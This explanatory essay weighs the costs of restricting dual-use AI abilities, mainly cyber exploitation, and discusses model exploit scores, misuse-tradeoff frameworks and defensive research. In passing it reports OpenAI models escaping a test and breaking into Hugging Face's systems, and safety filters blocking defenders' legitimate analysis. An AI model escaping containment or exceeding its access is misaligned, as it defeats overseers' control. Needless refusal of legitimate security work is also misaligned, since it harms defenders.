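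Epoch observed that reports of serious flaws across 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and a large enough search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools.

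Epoch concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, while the improvement in exploiting them was clearly large. So for a time, models were better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. This helps defenders, who can use a model to find and repair flaws before it becomes much good at attacking them. But it doesn't show that a developer can keep the two skills separate, because nobody was deliberately keeping Opus 4.6's exploit score low, and the next model mostly closed the gap.

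### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to limit the harmful ability in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. It described these efforts as an experiment during training and did not publish the method, so readers can judge the outcome only from the scores.

Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, 0.7 points below Opus 4.6's 73.8% under the same test settings. With 1,507 tasks, a difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic had first reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6, but it then changed the settings of the software that runs the test to draw out more of the model's ability. Comparing Opus 4.7 with that earlier score would therefore wrongly suggest a gain of 6.5 points.

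Programming scores rose over the same period. SWE-bench measures how often a model resolves problems in real software, and the figures below come from the newsletter handyai. Anthropic excluded SWE-bench problems that the model might have memorised and found that it still led Opus 4.6. CursorBench is a test run by the maker of a programming tool.

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
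| CyberGym, new settings | 73.8% | 73.1% | −0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 87.6% | +6.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4% | 64.3% | +10.9 |
| CursorBench | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Epoch's general index | 156 | 157 | +1 |

Whether this counts as a success depends on what cyber score one would have expected if Anthropic had done nothing. If hacking skill comes largely from programming skill, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, then a flat cyber score alongside a 7 to 12-point rise in programming suggests that the two were separated. But Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* puts the model only one point above its predecessor on the general index. With so small a general gain, one would expect an almost flat cyber score even without any intervention.

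The other cyber results were also mixed. In a test of exploits for old Firefox flaws, the share of attempts that got at least partway rose from about 23% to 45%, while complete exploits stayed near 1%. The 45% figure was changed to 35% in the system card for Opus 4.8 a month later. But Opus 4.6 got further than Opus 4.7 when Britain's AI Security Institute had both attack a simulated company network. To show what the intervention did, Anthropic would have had to publish results for a second copy of the model trained without it. The evidence is compatible with a modest effect or none.

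### Leaving out cyber training

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026). The company says it "intentionally avoided" training them on cyber tasks, in a passage from the Opus 5 announcement that Willison quotes.

The models' cyber skills grew anyway. The CyberGym score rose from 73.1% for Opus 4.7 to 78.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic then dropped CyberGym because it considered the test too easy for the best models, so the Firefox test gives the longest comparison. In the Firefox test, each model gets 250 attempts to turn known crashes into exploits. The figures for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come from the earlier system card, and those for Opus 5 and Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

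| Model | At least partial success | Complete exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% |

Opus 5 produced complete exploits six times as often as Opus 4.8, without any deliberate cyber training. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general gains in capability. This is fairly strong evidence that developers can't keep a harmful skill from improving just by not training a model on it.

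Leaving out the practice may still have slowed the skill's development. Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at the early stages of an attack and clearly worse at the last one. An internal test shows this better than the Firefox test, in which the model starts from crashes that another model has already found. In the internal test, the model has to find a flaw by itself from each of about 830 starting points in open-source software. Opus 5 made at least some progress on 79.4% of them and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Mythos 5 produced 13 complete exploits, compared with four for Opus 5.

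Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* calls the model the new state of the art on tests of coding and office work, though still behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that it scored 162.1 on Anthropic's version of the general index, against 161 for Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos 5. By the third step of the procedure, Opus 5 therefore seems weaker at exploits than its general capability predicts.

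Opus 5's lack of cybersecurity training may not explain why it scored lower than Mythos Preview on complete Firefox exploits. thezvi suspects that model size matters too, because a bigger model may gain more on the longest and most complex tasks than on everyday ones. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for cybersecurity either, yet that model beat Opus 5 by 18 points, three months earlier. Anthropic "intentionally avoided" such training for Opus 5, which could mean that it also removed training tasks that happened to involve security. But if the two models had similarly little cybersecurity practice, something else accounts for much of the gap.

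The size of the gap also depends on how the harm is defined. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 of attacking a small, weakly defended network from the inside. These simulations contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model may not need to excel at writing new exploits. Opus 5 shows some separation if the concern is attacks on browsers, but hardly any if it is attacks on small businesses with old software.

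Anthropic had already described Sonnet 5, an earlier and less capable model than Opus 5, in similar terms. It did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks, and thinks that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general capability. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, so a gap remained between the Opus line and the strongest models. With Opus 5.5, however, the company stopped treating that gap as a reason for lighter protection. It launched Opus 5.5 with cybersecurity safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, the first time it had done so for an Opus model.

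## Deciding when restricting an ability is worth its cost

When a harmful ability comes along with useful ones, as it did in the later Opus models, restricting it usually hurts legitimate users too. A developer therefore has to compare the misuse a restriction would prevent with the good work it would block. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a framework for this comparison that covers misuse ranging from fake pictures to chemical weapons.

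### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide a misuse into three stages, which they call the *misuse chain*: someone obtains the abilities they need, the misuse does harm, and victims and authorities respond. Suppose a fraudster uses a language model to email a company's accountant, posing as the chief executive. Besides the model, the fraudster needs a convincing email account and somewhere to receive the money. The company can reduce the harm with a mail filter or a rule that two people must approve large payments. If the fraud succeeds anyway, the bank may reverse the transfer and the police may make an arrest.

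Restricting an ability means intervening at the first stage. A developer might train the model to be bad at the task, filter its outputs, check who its users are, or keep its weights private. Restrictions can also apply to things other than AI, such as the chemicals an attacker would need to make a poison.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the later stages, because people know more by then. A thief and a network's own security staff could ask how to break into the network in exactly the same words. A bank that sees a company's savings leaving for a newly opened foreign account has much more evidence to judge from. This is partly why societies mostly punish crimes instead of restricting access to tools, with exceptions such as treaty controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

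Some restrictions are useful mainly because they make the later stages of dealing with misuse work better. If a developer logs what its model produced and for whom, ordinary users can keep using the model as before, but the police have records they can investigate.

### The trade-off as an inequality

Anderljung and Hazell call the balance between misuse prevented and legitimate use lost the *misuse-use tradeoff*, and express it as a product of ratios. It is easier to work with as an inequality. Over one year, let

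- *H* be the harm from misuse that remains despite existing defences and punishments,
- *m* be the share of that harm the restriction would prevent,
- *B* be the value of legitimate use,
- *u* be the share of that value the restriction would destroy, and
- *C* be the cost of running the restriction.

The restriction is worth having if

*mH* > *uB* + *C*.

If *C* is negligible, dividing both sides by *uB* gives (*H*/*B*) × (*m*/*u*) > 1. Anderljung and Hazell call *H*/*B* the value ratio and *m*/*u* the targetedness ratio. (Their verbal definition of targetedness is upside down, but their formula has it this way round, and so does their argument.)

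It is easy to overestimate *m*. If a filter stops 80% of attackers but three-quarters of them switch to another model, *m* is only 20%. *B* is easy to underestimate, because legitimate use also benefits people other than the user. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of academics who lose access to a leading model and can no longer examine it for flaws.

They think a restriction is most likely to be justified when measures at the other stages don't work well, when the harm is large, and when the restriction can target misuse without affecting much else. Nuclear weapons are their example of weak measures at later stages. Governments try to keep the weapons from spreading because nobody can reliably stop a missile. The harm can be large relative to the benefit, as with DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs. Little is lost if a restriction destroys all the value of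 such an app. The harm can also be large in absolute terms, which justifies spending more on a precise restriction. In a shorter summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they say that a restriction may be justified even if only some of these conditions hold.

### A rare catastrophe and a common nuisance

Suppose a company runs a model that designs drugs. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses it in an attack that does $200 billion of damage, so the expected damage, *H*, is $200 million a year. The company considers serving only users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

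Another company's writing model helps fraudsters carry out 100,000 frauds a year at an average of $300 each, so *H* is $30 million. The company could block every message that looks like a scam, or it could allow them and suspend accounts that send thousands in a bank's name. All the numbers are invented.

| | Drug model: check users | Writing model: block messages | Writing model: suspend accounts |
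|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, *H* | $200m | $30m | $30m |
| Share prevented, *m* | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Value of use, *B* | $500m | $2,000m | $2,000m |
| Share lost, *u* | 4% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Running cost, *C* | $10m | $1m | $2m |
| Benefit, *mH* | $80m | $9m | $6m |
| Total cost, *uB* + *C* | $30m | $41m | $3m |
| Worth it? | Yes | No | Yes |

Blocking messages prevents more fraud than suspending accounts, but it is the worse policy because it hinders so many honest people. Even mild misuse can justify a restriction that is precise enough.

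Whether to check the drug model's users depends heavily on the yearly chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. Checking stops being worthwhile if that chance is below about 1 in 2,700, and an expert's estimate could easily be wrong by more than that. The writing company is in a much better position because it can count frauds, try the filter on a small share of its users for a month, and reverse its decision.

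In the catastrophic case, there are two reasons to lean towards restriction even when the two sides of the inequality are close. The inequality treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $200 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million, but people who buy fire insurance knowingly pay more than their average loss to avoid ruin. The choice not to restrict may also be irreversible, since a company can stop checking its users next year but can't take back weights it has published.

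### Toxins, images and phishing

Anderljung and Hazell apply their framework to three cases. The first builds on a demonstration that Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published in 2022. They took a drug-discovery model that normally penalises molecules likely to be toxic and changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated more than 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than known nerve agents. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof.

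The molecules existed only on a computer, and an attacker would still have to make one and spread it. In a sceptical reply titled *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough such agents. This is a fair objection to attributing the whole harm of a chemical attack to the model, because a longer list of candidates adds little if the attacker's main difficulty is making the poison.

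Anderljung and Hazell still favour restricting such models. They suggest offering the models only through an online service that withholds the most toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results to develop countermeasures. They concede that people could train their own models, since Urbina and colleagues used public data and software. They also think controls outside AI, such as chemical suppliers screening their orders, probably matter more.

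Their second case is harmful images, such as sexual pictures of real people who haven't consented. They are doubtful about filtering users' requests, and expect filters to block many more innocent requests than harmful ones. A filter may miss a request for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid" but block a swimmer's request that mentions breast stroke. They prefer invisible marks that let a social media site recognise a generated picture and label or remove it. They want developers to hold back a general release until such detection works.

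*Spear phishing*, the third case, means tricking a particular person with a message that seems to come from someone they trust. A model can write these messages cheaply, but the text may look just like an ordinary business email, and a determined criminal could finetune a model to write it anyway. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect the most from screening incoming mail, for example by flagging addresses nearly identical to those of the recipient's contacts. This check works whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

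This is fortunate, because machine-written text was hard to detect at the time. An OpenAI detector caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. If 100 out of 1,000 emails were machine-written, the detector would flag 26 of them along with 81 of the 900 written by people, so about three-quarters of the emails it flagged would be human-written.

The verdicts differ mainly because some outputs reveal more about their purpose than others. Software can estimate a molecule's toxicity, and few drug researchers need the most toxic results, so a filter can be fairly precise. Software can also recognise a nude picture, but not whether the subject agreed to it. A phishing email can match a real one word for word. Later defences differ too, since a mail filter can stop a fraudulent message but nothing comparable protects a crowd exposed to poison.

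### When publishing helps defenders

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply the idea to research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asking whether publishing a result is more useful to people who want to cause harm or to people who want to prevent it.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after an argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the full model. Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that many of these arguments came from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them.

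Publishing a result helps attackers who can apply it and would not otherwise have it. Those who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the result but not to discover it. Publishing a scientific insight helps the most skilled attackers, while ready-made code helps less skilled ones and trained weights help those who couldn't afford the training.

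Defenders benefit only if they didn't already know about the problem and can do something about it. Someone has to work on a solution, an effective one has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at risk.

Software flaws are well suited to disclosure. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

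Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles these cases more than it resembles a software flaw, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases". They leave out the other benefits of openness,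 such as faster science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. They argue that a researcher should instead ask what the whole field should do. This makes sense for a rule that binds everyone, such as a conference's publication policy, but is less convincing for a single laboratory. If ten others are about to publish, one laboratory's silence prevents very little, even if it would be good for all eleven to keep quiet.

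### Software has become harder to patch in time

By 2026, software no longer fitted the favourable picture so well. AI had made flaws much easier to find without speeding up repairs to match. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, several maintainers of these projects asked Anthropic to slow down.

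About five months into Project Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. Anthropic had not yet reported most of the findings to anyone, so that proportion is misleading. Among those it had reported and not withdrawn, about 9% were fixed. Maintainers had received some of these reports only recently, so even 9% slightly understates their responsiveness.

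The industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. Anthropic says this gives users time to update. But Aspen Digital reports that the average time from disclosure to the first attack has fallen below one day, while organisations take a median of 43 days to deal fully with flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Many users therefore install the patch only after attacks have begun.

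### Saxe's case for wide availability

Joshua Saxe formerly led technical work on AI security at Meta and has since co-founded a security company. In July 2026, he argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that strong cyber abilities should be widely available because defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so Saxe thinks defenders have more to gain from better tools.

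Saxe adds that attackers don't need the restricted models. Open-weight models are only months behind, and an attacker can finetune one for hacking and run it where no company is watching. A closed model is a risky choice for a criminal because its developer can monitor the account and shut it down. Uren (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restriction can now achieve little.

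In terms of the inequality, Saxe thinks *m* is small because attackers can go elsewhere, and *uB* is large because much of the use that a restriction blocks would have prevented crime. The second point is specific to dual-use abilities like hacking, where a filter that stops a thousand security engineers from finding flaws leaves those flaws for others to exploit.

For example, in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody intended this, so it wasn't misuse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

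Saxe's proposal for closed models still includes monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response, which Anderljung and Hazell would count as a well-targeted restriction. Saxe mainly disagrees with those who would withhold a closed model from the general public, refuse most security work on it, or keep strong models from becoming open-weight.

### The case for restriction

More people and computers don't help defenders who can't use them. Aspen Digital also wants wider access to AI for defence, but warns that providing models without people who can check the results "delivers noise without signal". In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Saxe agrees that defence is very uneven. A large bank may employ hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network may have one IT technician and another who has picked up some security skills. Criminals often target organisations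 like the hospital network.

Even if the most skilled attackers gain little from an ability, restricting it could keep many weaker ones from catching up. In the same interview, Saxe suggests that weaker government hacking programmes might benefit more than the best ones, since they could use AI instead of spending a decade training people. Those programmes are in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

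Both sides cite the gap between open and closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the open model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a similar gap for the later GLM-5.3. Saxe concludes from such a short gap that restriction is futile, whereas AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

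Which side is right depends on how many weaknesses defenders fix during the delay. If they fix none, a six-month delay only postpones the same attacks. If they fix half of the serious ones, it could prevent a lot of harm, and giving vetted defenders the model during those months would help them do it. The slow repairs under Project Glasswing make the head start less valuable, but they also undermine Saxe's expectation that defenders will benefit more than attackers when everyone gets the tools at the same time.

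Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* warns that attacks could become much more frequent and less predictable if others release such models without safeguards. The release of GLM-5.3 partly tested this warning. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that it had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and he saw little sign of disaster more than a month after its release. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) offers a plausible reason, which is that ordinary criminals were still succeeding with years-old flaws and had no need to find new ones.

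Then came a wave of serious flaws nicknamed "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the earlier judgement but admitted being nervous about it. The wave is poor evidence for either side, because defenders may have found the disclosed flaws first. There had also been real attacks. Aspen Digital describes one that Google stopped, in which Google believes criminals used AI to help exploit a previously unknown flaw. It also describes a ransomware operation in which an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds.

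### Facts that would settle it

On this evidence, Saxe has a good case for making closed models widely available with monitoring. The developer can see abuse as it happens and tighten access if the harm grows, and the Hugging Face incident shows that blunt filters hinder defenders. The case for releasing more capable open-weight models is weaker. Saxe's main argument is that computers in democracies will otherwise come to depend on models that China indirectly controls. That is a serious worry, but Saxe doesn't estimate the size of the danger, and a mistaken release couldn't be undone.

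Investigators could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by finding out which models attackers use. Restricting closed models does little if most attackers use downloaded ones (*m* is small), but does more if many still open accounts with the leading companies. It would also help to know what share of successful break-ins depends on newly discovered flaws rather than stolen passwords and unpatched software. If that share is tiny, a better exploit-writing model matters much less.

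Developers could measure how often their filters stop genuine security work, and governments could track how long small organisations take to install a patch. A six-month lead would be worth having if hospitals took three months to patch, but would protect them very little if they took two years. Saxe knows of no American or allied government body that tracks how attackers are using AI, and is trying to recruit someone to run an independent organisation that would.

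## Choosing abilities and problems that help more than they harm

Every restriction on a dual-use ability hinders its honest users in some way. A research group still choosing its next project may be able to avoid this problem by working on something of little use to criminals. But researchers can describe almost any project as beneficial, so a funder comparing proposals needs to judge them on more than good intentions.

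### Four tests

In the *attacker test*, the group estimates an ability's offence-defence balance before anyone builds it, by working out whether an attacker would gain as much from it as a defender. Spotting tumours is of no use to a blackmailer, for example, but a model that guesses passwords helps anyone who runs it.

The *sharing test* is whether people can use a product without having the ability that made it. For example, a hospital can install a patch without owning a model that finds software flaws. A programming assistant does worse because its users need the assistant itself.

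The *spillover test* concerns *spillover*, the improvement that research aimed at one ability brings to other abilities, including harmful ones. A collection of labelled breast scans has very little spillover, while a training method that helps models reason for longer has a great deal, regardless of its intended use.

Finally, the *timing test* is whether the benefit would have come soon anyway. If two companies are about to release the same tool, a third team that builds it may bring the benefit forward by only a few weeks.

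A rough formula combines the answers. Let *D* be the yearly benefit to defenders and other honest users, *A* the yearly harm that attackers do with the ability, and *S* the yearly net harm from spillover. If the project brings the ability forward by *t* years and the spillover by *s* years, the project is worth *t*(*D* − *A*) − *sS*, before subtracting its own costs.

Suppose *D* is $100 million, *A* is $20 million and *S* is $30 million. A project that brings everything forward by a year is worth $50 million. But suppose rivals would have released the tool three months later, while nobody else would have found the project's training method for a year. The tool's net benefit falls to $20 million and the spillover still costs $30 million, so the project does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence, especially *S*, but publishing a powerful general method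 in a crowded field is clearly a bad idea.

### Machine-checked proofs for software

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has some property on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build other software. Such proofs used to take experts years. For example, the proof for the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years.

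The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. *Fuzzing* means running a program on semi-random inputs until one of them crashes it. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program fail. A 64-megabyte input contains about 500 million bits, so there are around 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

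In the earlier example of the overlong name, a fuzzer finds the flaw only if it tries a name of more than 100 characters. An attempt to prove that every name fits will fail at 101 characters, which exposes the missing check. OpenNET reports that the project found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including an overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The proofs do very well on the sharing test. They run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, but nobody has to read them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small, verified checking program rejects any invalid proof. A maintainer who distrusts both Anthropic and its model can therefore run the checker and rely on the result. A proof that code is sound also gives attackers no hint of a flaw, whereas a patch, though easy to share, lets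 them compare the old and new versions to learn what was wrong.

The sharing isn't complete, though, because each proof covers only one compiled program. A maintainer who changes the code needs a new proof, and one who updates a library every month needs continuing access to a model that can write new proofs.

The attacker test is less one-sided than it seems, because a failed proof points to a flaw, and a criminal could attempt proofs to find flaws. But this would be laborious, and simpler methods may work better. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the unstated rules of how it should work, and the simplest methods did best. A criminal with a capable model therefore probably doesn't need 600,000 lines of mathematics to find a flaw.

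No-crash proofs also don't rule out logic bugs, such as a shop's website refunding the same order twice without crashing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to those 239 entry points into the libraries, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, warn that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating correctly what the program is supposed to do.

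Galois, another verification company, is more hopeful. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests that if proofs become easy enough to produce, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw. That would matter a lot, given how slowly maintainers repaired the flaws found under Project Glasswing. But the proofs would have to cover far more than crashes.

Spillover depends on whether researchers train a model or only use one. Using an existing model to write proofs doesn't make it better at other things, but training a model to write better proofs might, since proof-writing seems to be a fairly general skill. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, for which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. Huan and colleagues found that training in mathematics can also carry over to programming.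 A funder who worries about spillover should therefore prefer funding verified libraries to funding a new method of training provers.

The timing test supports the same conclusion. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a whole program running on the more common x86 processors. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) describes a surge of verification start-ups over the past year. The general technique would clearly have arrived without any one of these teams. It is much less clear that anyone would have applied it to these 123 libraries, because thousands of companies use such code and few feel responsible for paying to secure it.

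### Breast screening

The attacker test is easy for AI-supported mammography. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI system. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and the AI group had no more false alarms than the standard group. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

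These percentages compare cancers found at screening with all cancers found, including those diagnosed between screenings. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, the figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. (Without AI, screening found 2.8 cancers for each one it missed. With AI it found 4.1, and 4.1 × 0.88 ÷ 2.8 is about 1.29.) Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have made the woman ill, and it will take years to learn whether fewer women die.

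Even so, this is an excellent candidate. A criminal can't do much with a tumour detector, a patient needs only the diagnosis, and a model that reads breast scans has little effect on what other models can do. Companies were already selling such software before the trial ended, so building another detector would do poorly on the timing test. But hospitals lacked good evidence that the software works, which a large trial supplies.

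Mammography also shows that an ability can pass all four tests without reducing misuse. It is worth having because it helps patients. A funder who wants to make crimes or attacks less harmful has to look for abilities that are harmless and also protect people.

### Outbreaks

Protection against disease fits that description, at least in part. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in a city's sewage and look for pathogens that nobody has reported yet. In 2022, British health authorities found poliovirus in London's sewage before any case of paralysis there, and offered another dose of vaccine to every child in the city aged one to nine. AI could help by picking out unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found two weeks earlier has infected about one twenty-fifth as many people.

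An attacker might use detection software to check whether a modified virus would escape notice. This is a bigger problem for software that compares samples with a list of known threats than for software that looks for growth, since a virus has to grow to spread. Air filters and good masks are even less useful to an attacker, because they work much the same way against natural and engineered viruses.

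Designing new treatments has more mixed effects. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that gene therapy uses viruses that can infect human cells and evade the immune system, properties a weapon-maker also wants. An outbreak programme can therefore favour research on recognising and blocking pathogens over designing them, although it will still need some vaccines.

Work on outbreaks does better on the timing test than breast screening does. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when failures harm customers immediately, as in air travel, and badly when the harm falls on third parties or takes years to appear. Few people will pay for a sewage monitor that mainly benefits people in other cities.

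### Forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation

Tools for thinking and bargaining are harder to judge. A good forecasting model can help a health ministry prepare for a bad winter, or help a fraudster guess which companies will be short of cash. The ministry can publish its forecast without releasing the model, so forecasting does well on the sharing test. But predicting events across many subjects takes broad knowledge and good reasoning, so improving it has a lot of spillover into other abilities. A safer project would apply existing models to neglected questions and keep a public record of how often they were right.

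In fact-checking, the skills of correcting and misleading people overlap. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers in conspiracy theories discuss their evidence with a language model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. But a propagandist would also want a model that can answer a person's particular reasons for believing something. A tool that finds the original source of a claim is probably a better choice than one that excels at persuasion, because it is less useful to a liar.

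Negotiation tools differ in whom they serve. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an AI mediator that read the opinions of a small group and drafted a statement the members could all support. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Every member can see and reject what such a mediator writes. An agent that bargains for only one side lacks this check, and an extortionist could use it as easily as a trade union could.

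### Lists of technologies to favour

The best-known list comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. The list includes sturdier infrastructure, protection against disease and better computer security. Buterin argues, partly on political grounds, that where defence is easy, people can stay safe without handing power to a strong protector. One example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it remain independent.

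It also includes what Buterin calls info-defence, which is harder because reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that emptying a stranger's bank account is theft, but people disagree about which political posts are misleading. Buterin therefore likes Community Notes, the system on the social network X that shows a correction when users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. One side can't easily push its own note through, so the system can pass the attacker test without a censor.

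*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts more weight on timing. It argues that even a small speed-up could matter a great deal if it means a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. It recommends tools that improve judgement (such as forecasting), help rivals make and verify agreements, or address particular risks (such as disease surveillance). Developers could speed up this work by collecting specialised data, building better software around existing models or setting aside computing power for it.

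Most of those methods have modest spillover, which is a strength of the proposal. One item on Forethought's list, automated research on AI safety, is riskier. A model that can design and run safety experiments can probably run most other machine-learning experiments too, so progress on such models may speed up the whole field.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposes a research programme on helping people and machines find ways to benefit each other. It covers four abilities: understanding what others want, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions that support cooperation. This research could help prevent disasters, from overfishing to war, if many of them happen because parties who would all prefer a deal fail to reach one.

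Dafoe and colleagues warn that people who cooperate well with each other may do so at the expense of everyone else, as when rival firms collude to keep prices high. Skills for cooperating can also serve coercion. Being able to make credible promises helps a buyer who offers to pay on delivery get better deals, but it also helps a ransomware gang that threatens to publish a hospital's files unless the hospital pays. Dafoe and colleagues add that cooperation often depends on some coercion, such as fines for those who break an agreement, so researchers can't simply leave out coercive skills.

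This makes the choice of project important, though it doesn't make the programme a bad idea. For example, work on verifying that both sides have kept a treaty seems much safer than work on making an agent's threats believable.

### When safety research speeds up everything else

Research can fail the spillover test even when its purpose is safety. A historical example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which Paul Christiano and others developed from the mid-2010s. People compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score *r*. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so if A scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to produce answers with higher scores.

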